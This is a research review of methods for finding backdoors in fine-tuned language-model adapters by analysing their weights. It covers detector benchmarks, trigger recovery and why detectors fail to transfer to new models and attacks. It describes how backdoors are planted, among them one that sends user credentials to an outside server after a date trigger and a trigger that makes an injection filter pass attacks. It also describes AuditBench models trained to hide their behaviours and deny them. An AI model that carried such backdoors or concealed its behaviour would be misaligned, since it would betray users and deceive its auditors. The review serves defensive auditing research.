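To train these classifiers, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters. Most settings have 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, and the attacker poisons 5 percent of the backdoored adapters' training examples. The triggers include rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. On adapters held out from training, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent for all eleven combinations of dataset and trigger on Llama-2-7B, and it did about as well on six other base models. On a film-review task, PEFTGuard scored about 99 percent, while four earlier detectors scored between 50 and 88 percent. PEFTGuard reached 97 percent accuracy after training on only 100 adapters.

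Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the convolutional layer. Averaging blocks of entries reduced accuracy from 98 to 50 percent, which is chance, while keeping only the largest entry in each block gave 89 percent. Positive and negative changes cancel in an average, so this result suggests the useful signal is in the larger individual changes.

One detector uses a billion inputs and another uses 20, yet both classify nearly every adapter correctly. The clean and poisoned adapters in these collections must therefore differ in some large and simple way, but that difference may not be the backdoor.

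### Comparing a suspect with its clean twin

*SilentCall* audits weights without a trained classifier by comparing the poisoned model directly with a twin trained on the harmless half of its data. The backdoored agent sends the user's credentials to an outside server once the system date reaches 2026. The audit measures each model's drift from the base model with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off value, between the share of a matrix's weights below that value in the base model and the share below it in the suspect model. The audit samples 100,000 weights from each matrix and reports the highest KS value it finds.

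For the 4-billion-parameter model, the highest value was 0.0067 in the poisoned model and 0.0030 in its twin, a ratio of 2.20. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46.

But the poisoned model had also trained on twice as many conversations, taking 398 training steps where its twin took 200. To rule out duration as the cause, the experimenters compared the finished twin with a copy of the poisoned model saved at step 199, and the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. This comparison is still not fully matched, because both runs lowered the learning rate gradually towards the end, and at step 199 the poisoned run's learning rate was still about half its peak. Adding up the learning rates of all the steps gives the poisoned copy roughly 60 percent more training than the twin. The twin drifted only about 5 percent further during its second hundred steps,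 so the extra training probably can't account for a ratio of 1.95, but it may account for part of the 1.25. A clean run on twice as many harmless conversations would have been a better control. There was also only one clean run at each size, so nobody knows how much two clean runs would differ.

A host could rarely train such a twin, because it would need the publisher's training settings, the training duration, and the harmless part of the publisher's data. Publishers often release none of these, and one who has planted a backdoor has good reason to misstate them. A host with the full training data could search it for poisoned examples instead. The *SilentCall* experiments did not test how closely the twin's training settings and duration must match the suspect's.

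### Why a backdoor might leave a mark

Training changes each weight matrix through many small adjustments, and the adjustment for a single token is an output direction multiplied by an input direction. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a desired response, so their adjustments point in nearly the same direction and add up. Ten adjustments of strength 1 that all use the same directions produce a delta with one singular value of 10 and a norm of 10, while ten whose directions are all at right angles produce ten singular values of 1 and a norm of only 3.2. On this account, a backdoor should raise both the norm and the top direction's share of the delta. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues similarly argue that a rule linking a trigger to a response is simple and so dominates the delta.

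Real training may not work so neatly. A model largely stops adjusting to examples it already gets right, so a simple rule may need only a small change. Harmless data can also be repetitive, as when a fine-tune teaches a model to answer every film review with "positive" or "negative". Petrowitsch and colleagues also note that poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data for their backdoored models. They expect the strongest directions in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune to reflect mainly the legitimate training, with the backdoor in weaker directions.

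Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues provide some direct evidence on this point. For the Llama adapters, they took the strongest output direction of one delta matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then looked for the first token related to "HACK" and counted it as 21st if it did not appear. Its average position was 4.75 in adapters with 5 percent poisoning and 9.59 with 3 percent. In these adapters the strongest direction often does carry part of the backdoor, which a difference in training recipe could not explain. At 1 percent, however, the average was 20.35, so the token was nearly always missing. Whatever separates lightly poisoned adapters from clean ones is therefore probably not a dominant direction that produces the attacker's message. (Finding the trigger, which is on the input side, is a harder problem.)

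### The backdoor or the training recipe?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not state which data carried their triggers, how much they used or how long they trained the poisoned adapters. If all the poisoned adapters came from one script that used less varied data or more training steps, a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising the script. Using five statistics does not remove this problem, because training time affects the norm and data variety can affect the other four.

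Khilar found that a change in training recipe can cause false positives. Khilar's detection score measures how far a suspect's delta departs from clean reference deltas, and it had produced no false positives when every model used the same recipe. But when Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of them scored 5 and 6 percent above the threshold. After Khilar rescaled each delta to the typical size of a clean one, none of the six clean models in that run exceeded the threshold, and the detector still caught every backdoored one. Rescaling corrects only for overall size, though, and a different dataset can also change a delta's shape.

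PEFTGuard has better controls, since Sun and colleagues drew the clean and poisoned training sets from the same task data. Its detector also worked under some changes to the fine-tuning setup. A classifier trained only on rank-256 LoRA adapters was at least 96 percent accurate at every rank from 8 to 2,048, although it often failed on types of trigger that were absent from its training data.

The results for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that drops less important directions during training, are much stranger. The classifier trained on ordinary LoRA had an AUC of 0.000 on these adapters, which means it scored every clean adapter above every backdoored one. The feature it relied on therefore separates the AdaLoRA adapters completely but in the opposite direction, which would be odd for a mark of the backdoor itself. Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank may alter how it stores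 a backdoor. A new classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters reached 100 percent accuracy, even though the backdoors in those adapters worked on only 11 percent of triggered prompts. So the classifier seems to detect that an adapter was trained on poisoned data, whether or not the backdoor works.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests the rival explanation most directly, by keeping the training recipe fixed. Each adapter is trained to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model label prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which try to slip unauthorised instructions to an AI system. All the adapters were trained on the same 546 examples for 200 steps, at the same rank and learning rate. Thirty poisoned adapters were also trained on 15 to 24 extra attack prompts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign", while four clean adapters had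 no extra examples.

Lelle calculated the norm of the delta for each of 196 matrices, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and measured how much these norms varied within an adapter. The variation was greater in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one, so the AUC was 1. If poisoning made no difference, the chance of the four clean adapters ranking lowest among the 34 would be 1 in 46,376. Lelle tried 19 statistics, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. Learning rate, duration and the main dataset were the same for all the adapters, so they can't explain the result either. This suggests that poisoned data can itself change the delta measurably.

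The difference is very small, however. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones started at 1.062. That gap is only about a third as wide as the clean range, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have landed among the poisoned ones. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the random seed that set an adapter's starting weights affected the norms more than the poison did.

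Lelle also did not find the dominant direction that the usual explanation predicts. The average norm separated poisoned from clean adapters almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, but measures of how far the top direction dominates had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle's conclusion that the idea is decisively rejected may be too strong, because entropy was also lower in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.81. The choice of backdoor may explain the disagreement with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. A model that must output "HACKED" has to learn a new response, whereas Lelle's adapters already had to learn to answer "benign" and only had to learn to give that answer in a new situation.

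The norms of the feed-forward matrices grew by 2 to 3 percent with poisoning, while those of the attention matrices, the only ones the other two detectors use, grew by about 1 percent or less. Growth was also a poor guide to where the backdoor operated. In one poisoned model, Lelle replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean model. Replacing the outputs of the type of matrix that had grown most reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73 percent to 10 percent at best, while replacing those of a type that had grown less reduced it to 3 percent.

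Even this small but real difference is useful only if the auditor knows how the adapter was trained. The threshold that worked perfectly at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle points out that an adapter's configuration file gives its rank, so a host can set a separate threshold for each rank. But the file may not give the learning rate, number of steps or dataset size, in which case the host would have to estimate their effect from the delta it is trying to judge.

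Lelle's experiment also lacks a control that matters for false positives. The clean adapters were trained without extra examples, so the test cannot distinguish poisoning from any other exception to the main task. For example, a company might have a good reason to teach its filter to accept messages that begin with an internal reference code. Two dozen examples of that rule could well raise the norms as much as two dozen poisoned ones.

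## Are there enough labelled fine-tunes, and do detectors carry over to new ones?

Researchers could settle that question by training more clean adapters of different kinds. A hosting service faces the broader question of whether a detector will work on fine-tunes that strangers made, using data and methods the detector's developers never tried. Answering it requires a collection of fine-tunes labelled with what each one learned. Several such collections exist and some are very large, but many contain near-copies of a few recipes (a recipe is the data, settings and method behind a fine-tune). Detectors often do much worse on recipes they weren't trained on.

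### Many adapters, few labels

Public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, as Grävinghoff and colleagues note, but usually without their training data. Lelle assumes that people who download an adapter cannot verify its data, its training procedure or who made it.

Confirmed harmful adapters are scarce. To confirm a backdoor, someone has to find the trigger or obtain the poisoned data. Labelling an adapter clean is no easier, because it requires ruling out a backdoor, which is what the detector is meant to do. Researchers get around this by training both harmful and ordinary adapters themselves and labelling the ones trained on ordinary data as clean.

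Even that label can mislead. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence programme started in 2020 to research hidden backdoors. It reports that models can develop "natural" trojans when nobody has attacked them. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Flagging such a model counts as a false positive under the label, but the detector may have found a real weakness.

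Each base model also needs its own collection, because even simple statistics typically take different values on different models. Lelle's best statistic for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about 40 percent lower on a 7-billion-parameter one, so a threshold from the smaller model would pass every adapter for the larger one, including poisoned ones. A change of rank can also require a new collection. Grävinghoff and colleagues had to train their own rank-2 versions of a public set of rank-1 adapters because nobody had released any.

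### What the collections contain

The largest collections are for image models, whose adapters are small and quick to train. *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025) released 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Each adapter was trained on 4 to 15 photographs of one kind of thing, such as a breed of dog, and is labelled with that kind. There are 264 kinds in ten groups. All the adapters have rank 1 and the same training settings, and the whole set took 2,096 GPU-hours, or about 75 seconds per adapter.

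Duszenko and Bielak also made a small set of 160 image adapters, half trained on "not safe for work" pictures and half on neutral ones. They report that a classifier can use the weights to tell the two halves apart. However, the harmful and neutral pictures came from different sources, so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between them. Eighty adapters trained on one class of harmful pictures are also very different from a language model with a hidden behaviour.

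Their main set does show how much a detector can gain from more examples. The best method for naming which of the ten groups an adapter's photographs came from was right 42 percent of the time with a collection of 1,000 adapters, 81 percent with 10,000 and 93 percent with 50,000. Some of this gain may come from overlap, because many test adapters must share photographs with training adapters. At an average of nine or ten photographs each, 50,000 adapters use nearly half a million, while ImageNet, the source, has roughly a thousand of each kind.

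One of the results is also hard to believe. Five summary statistics of the whole adapter reached 93 percent, as did all 99,648 of its weights, while hundreds of statistics taken layer by layer reached only 64 percent. An error in the evaluation seems more likely than five numbers holding that much information.

Near-copies are also a problem in the image collection that Grävinghoff and colleagues used. Each of its 64,974 adapters teaches an image generator one synthetic face, but there are only 9,256 different faces, with a median of six adapters per face. They split a sample of the adapters into training and test sets by adapter rather than by face, and they acknowledge that the same face can appear in both. A backdoor detector has the same problem if its training and test adapters were all made with the same script and dataset.

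Collections for language models are smaller or less varied. PADBench, which Sun and colleagues built for PEFTGuard, covers five base models and includes labels for both backdoored and clean adapters. But it contains only query and value matrices, so it can't be used to test detectors on feed-forward matrices, where Lelle found the larger effect. Diff Interpretation Tuning's *loras* is a public 4.16-terabyte collection of the adapters that Goel and colleagues made. Its folders include hidden topics, news summaries, and tests with new triggers and ranks. The table also lists two collections discussed below, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) and *LoRAcles*.

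| Collection | Base model | Size | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PADBench, from Sun and colleagues | Five language models, including Llama-2-7B and 13B | 13,300 adapters | Backdoored or clean, and type of attack |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Language models, including Qwen3-4B and 8B | 4.16 terabytes | Hidden topic, trigger or news story |
| *LoRAcles* | Language models of 14 to 70 billion parameters | About 27,600 training entries | Questions and answers about the training documents |
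| AuditBench, from Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, with versions for Qwen 3 14B | 56 models on the main base | One of 14 hidden behaviours |
| Duszenko and Bielak | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (images) | 100,000 adapters, plus 160 | Kind of thing pictured; harmful or neutral |
| Faces used by Grävinghoff and colleagues | A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (images) | 64,974 adapters | Attributes of the face |

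### AuditBench and its four recipes

AuditBench is small, but Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately varied how they trained its models. They trained each one, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

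They implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model to imitate 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 behaved that way, so the training data describes the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. With both methods, all the trained models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The labels therefore describe what the models do, which makes them better than labels that only record what was in the training data.

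Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which a model that was really hiding something might not do. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions, had another model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The first trains a model to imitate the rewritten answers. The second, called KTO, also penalises the original confessions, and it made the models more secretive. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

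This design allows a good test of transfer, because an auditor can develop a method on one recipe and try it on the same behaviours produced by another. AI agents that ran the models identified the behaviour in 51 percent of attempts on the easiest recipe and 22 percent on the hardest, averaged over a range of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one recipe can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

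AuditBench has drawbacks for weight-only audits. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a separate adapter against confession and added it to the one for the behaviour, so the delta mixes the behaviour with its concealment. All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour. An auditor can use them to test whether a method names the right behaviour, but would need ordinary fine-tunes from elsewhere to measure false positives. Those fine-tunes would also have to include the PRISM-4 persona, or a detector could learn to recognise PRISM-4 instead of the hidden behaviour.

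### Labels that come free

Self-supervised labelling avoids having to examine each adapter. Researchers choose documents, train an adapter on them, and derive the label from the same documents. *LoRAcles* uses this method to train language models that take deltas as input. It trains each adapter on 1 to 22 web documents and labels it with a question and its answer. If the document gives advice on managing asthma, the question might be what the model was trained to know, and the answer would describe inhaler technique and ways to avoid dust.

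The adapters' learning rates differ by up to a factor of about three, and the number of passes through the documents ranges from one to three. This variation is an advantage over a collection with one fixed training recipe, because a reader has to handle different training strengths. There are about 27,600 training entries and two held-out sets of 175, and making more requires only documents and computing time.

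The main weakness is that the expected answers describe the training documents, whether or not the adapter learned their contents. For example, one question is about how the model would describe the Angelfish Blue Hole, an underwater cave in the Bahamas. The expected answer includes the cave's maximum depth of 67 metres, but the model may not have learned that figure after two passes through the text. A weight reader would then lose marks for correctly leaving out the depth and gain marks for a good guess based on the topic.

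Ordinary web pages also contain no triggers, secret loyalties or training against confession. A reader can learn from them how a topic shows up in a delta, but not how a condition such as "only when the user works for a certain company" does. Side effects are missing too, such as a model that refuses fewer harmful requests after training on harmless text. The answer to all four yes-or-no questions in the dataset's public preview is "yes". If the rest are similar, a reader could get them right without looking at the delta.

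### The fall from 1.00 to 0.65

Lelle's study is a useful test of transfer because it changes the base model and keeps nearly everything else the same. The variation in norms had perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lelle then trained 23 adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B with the same task, trigger, rank and number of steps. Four were clean, and the other 19 were trained on data that included 3 to 50 poisoned examples.

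On the larger model, pairing each of the four clean adapters with each of the 19 poisoned ones gives 76 pairs. The poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of them, for an AUC of 0.645, which the paper also reports as 0.64 and 0.65. None of the other statistics Lelle tried did better than 0.70.

In the 7B group, the statistic misses working backdoors as well as very weak ones, so weak backdoors alone don't explain the drop. With three poisoned examples, the trigger worked only 6 percent of the time. The three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had a success rate of 96 percent, but their average score on the statistic was 6.13 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the clean average.

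The random seed explains more of the variation in scores than poisoning does. Adapters with one seed scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in the same units) however much poison they contained, while those with another scored between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning moved the average score by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of it on the 7B model. The uneven choice of seeds may even have made the detector look better than it is, since nine of the 19 poisoned adapters used the highest-scoring seed, compared with one of the four clean ones.

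The failure is clear, but 0.645 is only a rough measure of it. With four clean adapters, a standard formula gives a 95 percent range of about 0.4 to 0.9. One model also can't establish that size is the cause, and Lelle acknowledges that Qwen 7B could be an outlier. Size could plausibly matter, though, because the backdoor became reliable with 15 poisoned examples on the larger model and 23 on the smaller one, so a larger model may need less change to learn the same behaviour.

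The statistic that had been perfect on Qwen 1.5B scored 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B, a different model of similar size. Another statistic, the average norm, perfectly separated three poisoned Llama adapters from three clean ones. But any one statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of doing that by luck, and Lelle tried many. An auditor with a new base model would not know which statistic to trust until they had trained a labelled set of adapters for it.

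### New attacks on the same base model

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, kept the base model fixed and changed the attack. Their detector, also called Z-PEFT, splits each query and value delta by attention head and reduces each piece to 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, such as the norm, entropy and stable rank. It does the same for the sum of the two deltas. For Llama-2-7B, this comes to 49,152 numbers per adapter, compared with more than a billion for PEFTGuard. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter from these numbers.

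They first trained detectors on one kind of trigger and tested them on another, using PADBench adapters for a news-sorting task. PEFTGuard's AUC fell from at least 0.996 on the kind of trigger it was trained on to an average of 0.815 on the others, although Sun and colleagues had concluded that it transfers to new attacks without retraining. Z-PEFT's AUC fell from at least 0.998 to an average of 0.872. Its lowest AUC was 0.601, when it was trained on triggers based on sentence structure and tested on ones based on rare words.

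Training on three kinds of trigger and testing on the fourth gave these AUCs:

| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics from layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

Z-PEFT did well here, although the comparison is a little unfair because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, just short of three passes through the data. More variety in training did not always help. A detector trained only on biblical style scored 0.996 on sentence-structure triggers, while one trained on three kinds of trigger together scored 0.910.

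The last column shows the first version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had been 97 percent accurate on their own adapters. On PADBench it performed close to chance. Its AUC was as low as 0.41 even on a kind of trigger it had trained on, so new attacks were not its only problem. The result doesn't rule out the whole approach, because PADBench lacks two of the four attention matrices that this detector normally adds up, and Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the revised version. But it does show that a detector can score nearly perfectly on one group's adapters and close to chance on another's.

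Pitzalis and colleagues then trained Z-PEFT on a broader mixture of tasks, ranks and types of adapter. When the training data included every type of attack, its overall AUC on new adapters was 0.999. When they left out Alpaca, an attack on instruction-following models, the AUC for that attack fell from 1.000 to 0.635. The AUC for AdaLoRA adapters fell from 1.000 to 0.263 when those were left out, a milder form of PEFTGuard's reversal on the same kind of adapter. Z-PEFT carried over much better to new ranks, with AUCs of at least 0.96 at every rank from 8 to 2,048.

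The abstract of the Z-PEFT paper also mentions unseen datasets, but the experiments don't really test them. Each one leaves out an attack, a rank or a type of adapter, while other adapters from the same dataset stay in the training data. The tests on other base models use a new detector for each, trained and tested on the same kinds of attack. Pitzalis and colleagues also set the threshold for their accuracy figures using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a hosting service would not know. (The AUCs don't depend on a threshold.)

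### What TrojAI found about scale

TrojAI tested detectors over several years on many kinds of model. The detectors used the weights of whole models instead of deltas, but they were built in a similar way, by training a classifier on weight statistics from labelled examples. One such detector had an AUC of 0.95 on language-processing models and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. Its AUC also varied within the same general task. On models that detect malicious software, it was 0.99 in two rounds and 0.72 in the third.

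Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, but gets much worse on large, complex ones. They suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many small weight changes in a large model but needs bigger changes in a small one. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection got worse as model size increased. They are cautious about attributing this to size itself, because larger models also gave the classifier more statistics to learn from without more examples, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

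This fits Lelle's result, but on PADBench, Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.998 on adapters for Llama-2-13B, which is nearly twice the size of the model on which Lelle's statistics failed. Z-PEFT was trained on hundreds of labelled adapters and tested on the same attack, whereas Lelle looked at one statistic at a time. Size alone therefore does not defeat a weight-only detector, but it may weaken the signal, so that detection takes more labelled examples, which are specific to a base model and an attack. Reese and colleagues did not cover models above 7 billion parameters, so their conclusion about scale is little direct evidence about a model the size of AuditBench's.

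### How many fine-tunes would be enough?

To show that a detector flags fewer than 1 percent of clean uploads, a hosting service would need to test it on roughly 300 clean fine-tunes and get no false positives. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Lelle's main experiment had four clean fine-tunes. A detector that flagged half of all clean adapters would still pass all four one time in 16.

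These 300 clean fine-tunes should each have their own dataset, with a randomly chosen rank, learning rate, training length and seed. Using ten datasets with 30 seeds each would test the detector on many new seeds but only ten new datasets. Some of the fine-tunes should include harmless exceptions to the main task, like the company filter that accepts an internal reference code.

Another 300 fine-tunes could repeat the same recipes with a backdoor added, so that a detector could not pick out the backdoored models by their recipe. Ten types of attack with 30 fine-tunes each would be a reasonable minimum. Catching all 30 of one type would suggest a detection rate of at least 90 percent for that type. The testers would leave each type out of training in turn, because a real attack may be of a type the detector has never seen. Even if the detector caught all ten types, it could still fail on as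 many as a quarter of other types, by the same arithmetic as before. Getting that figure below a tenth would take about 30 types. The real risk could be higher, because attackers don't choose their methods at random.

The total is about 600 fine-tunes for each base model. A second group should train some of them with its own code. PADBench already has more than 20 times as many adapters, but they come from only five datasets and six types of attack.

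## Can the trigger of a backdoor be read from the weights?

Detectors trained on hundreds of labelled fine-tunes only report whether each suspect model has a backdoor. Khilar's method needs about six clean fine-tunes and no backdoored ones, and it returns a word that should be part of the trigger. This is more useful to an auditor, who can test the word. The method found part of the trigger in every ordinary backdoored model in its main test. But the models were small, and a word can also score highly just because it was repeated in the training data.

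### How the ranking works

A backdoored model has to react to its trigger, so fine-tuning must change how some matrices respond to the trigger's tokens. Khilar looks for this change in the matrices that read a token's activation: the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the input matrices of the feed-forward block. The salience of a token k at a given layer is

σ(k) = the average, over these matrices, of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

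where x(k) is the activation that reaches the matrix when the token is k, and the bars stand for length. If a delta turns one token's activation into an output of length 10 and another's into one of length 5, the first token has twice the salience of the second.

Khilar measures x(k) in the base model and averages it over the five sentence openings. Each layer changes the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for the token before the first layer, so the embedding is simpler to use but approximates x(k) less well in deeper layers. Khilar compared the two methods on twelve backdoored models, eight of which had some early layers frozen during training, which pushed the signal deeper. The embeddings led to the right word in eight models, and the base model's activations did so in all twelve, counting variants in capitalisation.

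Salience alone is a poor guide, because fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same directions. When Khilar computed it for every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what salience measures is therefore a property of the base model. The method corrects for this by asking whether a token's salience is unusual for a fine-tune of that base:

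1. The auditor takes six clean fine-tunes and sets one aside as a reference. Subtracting the reference's weights from the suspect's, instead of the base's, gives the ΔW in the formula.
2. The other five fine-tunes form ten pairs. The auditor subtracts one member of each pair from the other, computes every token's salience, and records its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) over the ten pairs.
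3. The suspect's standard score for each token is z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
4. The auditor repeats this for the attention and feed-forward matrices at layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest score.
5. The method returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

Suppose that among the clean pairs, the token with a salience of 10 averages 9 with a standard deviation of 2, and the token with a salience of 5 averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Their standard scores are 0.5 and 3, so the second token now ranks first.

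In one comparison on the same weights, the standard score found the trigger in all three models and raw salience found it in none. In earlier experiments, however, raw salience found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2 models or the three Pythia models. Khilar's conclusion that the method recovers nothing without the standard score is therefore too strong. Auditors still need the standard score, because they can't tell in advance whether raw salience will work on their base model.

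### The "Quartz ledger:" test

The model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" splits the phrase into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Khilar also trained it to ignore five decoys: "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". After each decoy, the training data gave the correct capital whatever the user suggested. The method used no information about the phrase, its length or whether there was a backdoor, and it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

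Khilar wrote down the scoring rule before the main test and counted a success only if the top word exactly matched a token of the trigger. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen models, which Khilar did not count because Qwen had learned the task badly. The 14 models share only six trigger phrases, each made of two unusual words and a colon. A method that worked on 60 percent of such phrases would still get all six right about one time in 20.

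The other limits are at least as important. Every model learned the same synthetic task about capital cities, and the models included in the count had about 360 million parameters. The largest model Khilar tried had 1.5 billion, and ranking words by raw salience put its trigger between 370th and 666th. Khilar never computed the standard score at that size, so nobody knows whether it would fail on larger models, as Lelle's statistics did. Khilar compares the method with a scanner that runs the suspect model, announced in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but did not run that scanner on the same models.

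Khilar's method also returns only words, so its last step would have discarded the three-digit codes that Goel and colleagues used as triggers. This may explain why it succeeded where their trained reader failed on every trigger.

### Earlier methods that read the embedding table

Khilar froze the embeddings during fine-tuning to rule out an easier source of evidence. Each token has its own row in the embedding table, so training on a trigger can shift its tokens' rows directly. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used these shifts to look for trigger words in BERT, an early language model. Ordinary fine-tuning moves common words more than rare ones, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency, so the team divided each word's shift by that logarithm. The trigger word scored 0.4353, and all others scored below 0.1. As a defence, the team restored the original embeddings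 of the 200 highest-scoring words.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest in which the method also helped. The organisers gave entrants five versions of Llama-2-7B, each with a different secret phrase that made it comply with harmful requests. The two best teams looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between the versions. For four of the five models, the winning team narrowed about 32,000 candidate tokens to between 33 and 62, then ran the model to search for a working phrase. The runner-up found that only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out in one model, guessed the missing pieces, and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matched the planted phrase except for a missing exclamation mark.

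Conditions in the contest were unusually good for finding triggers. A quarter of the training data was poisoned, and the other four models were near-ideal references because they were trained the same way with different triggers. Rando and colleagues say that an auditor is unlikely to have such models. Petrowitsch and colleagues had only the base model for comparison. When they ranked words by embedding shift in five fully fine-tuned models, the trigger words placed anywhere from 40th to 8,106th.

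The signal also gets weaker when the rest of the model is trained too. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, measured how much further the embeddings of trigger tokens moved than those of ordinary tokens in BERT. The gap was about 0.1 when they trained only the embeddings, but 0.01 when they trained every weight. Their defence trains only the embeddings, which requires the poisoned data that an auditor rarely has. LoRA adapters usually leave the embedding table unchanged, so there is usually no shift to measure. Khilar's method can still work in principle, because it uses the layers above the table.

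### A trigger, or just a repeated phrase?

Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on the trigger being much more common in the poisoned data than in ordinary text, but the same is true of a product name in a company's harmless fine-tuning data. Standardising against clean fine-tunes doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor who doesn't know the name can't include it in those models' training data.

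Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with a related method on a 4-billion-parameter model. They took the strongest input directions of each matrix that reads activations, and ranked words by how closely their activations in the suspect aligned with one of those directions. This requires running the suspect, but a variant uses only the embeddings, so it needs only the weights. For every backdoored model, they also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The table shows the best rank of any trigger word among 72,558 words.

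| Trigger | Backdoored model | Harmless control | Backdoored model, suspect never run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" | 811 | 106 | 1,591 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 150 | 643 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tune | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 197 |

Wherever the method finds the trigger in the backdoored model, it also finds it in the control. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to read a word during fine-tuning, but not that the word triggers any behaviour. In the first two models, the top words were "hate" and "whale", which come from the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. They ranked highest because that behaviour dominated the training data. Decoding a delta's output directions into words is a more direct way to look for the behaviour. The word "assistant" also ranked in the top five for all six backdoored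 models. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not use clean reference fine-tunes, which would probably have removed "assistant" from the top five.

Khilar's decoys only partly rule out the same explanation. Each decoy phrase was as common as the trigger, but "ledger" appears in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one, so the method might pick out "ledger" just because it is more frequent. Some of Khilar's earlier experiments suggest frequency explains part of the signal. With the base model as reference, "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol". It ranked 107th in an honest twin, which apparently saw the same phrases with correct answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model. In another experiment, when Khilar used a reference that had seen such phrases, the method found the trigger for four of six phrases instead of all six, and returned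 a decoy's word for the other two.

### Correlate or mechanism?

Even when the top word is right, the weights that reveal it may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still worked on 97 percent of triggered prompts. Khilar concludes that the statistic finds a correlate of the trigger, not its mechanism. But the scan covers only some matrices in five of the first nine layers, so another possibility is that the unscanned weights can sustain the backdoor on their own. Khilar's other resets fit this explanation. Restoring any four neighbouring layers did not stop the backdoor, but restoring layers cumulatively stopped it after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models.

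The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first. An auditor who relied on the ranking alone would reject a model whose backdoor no longer works.

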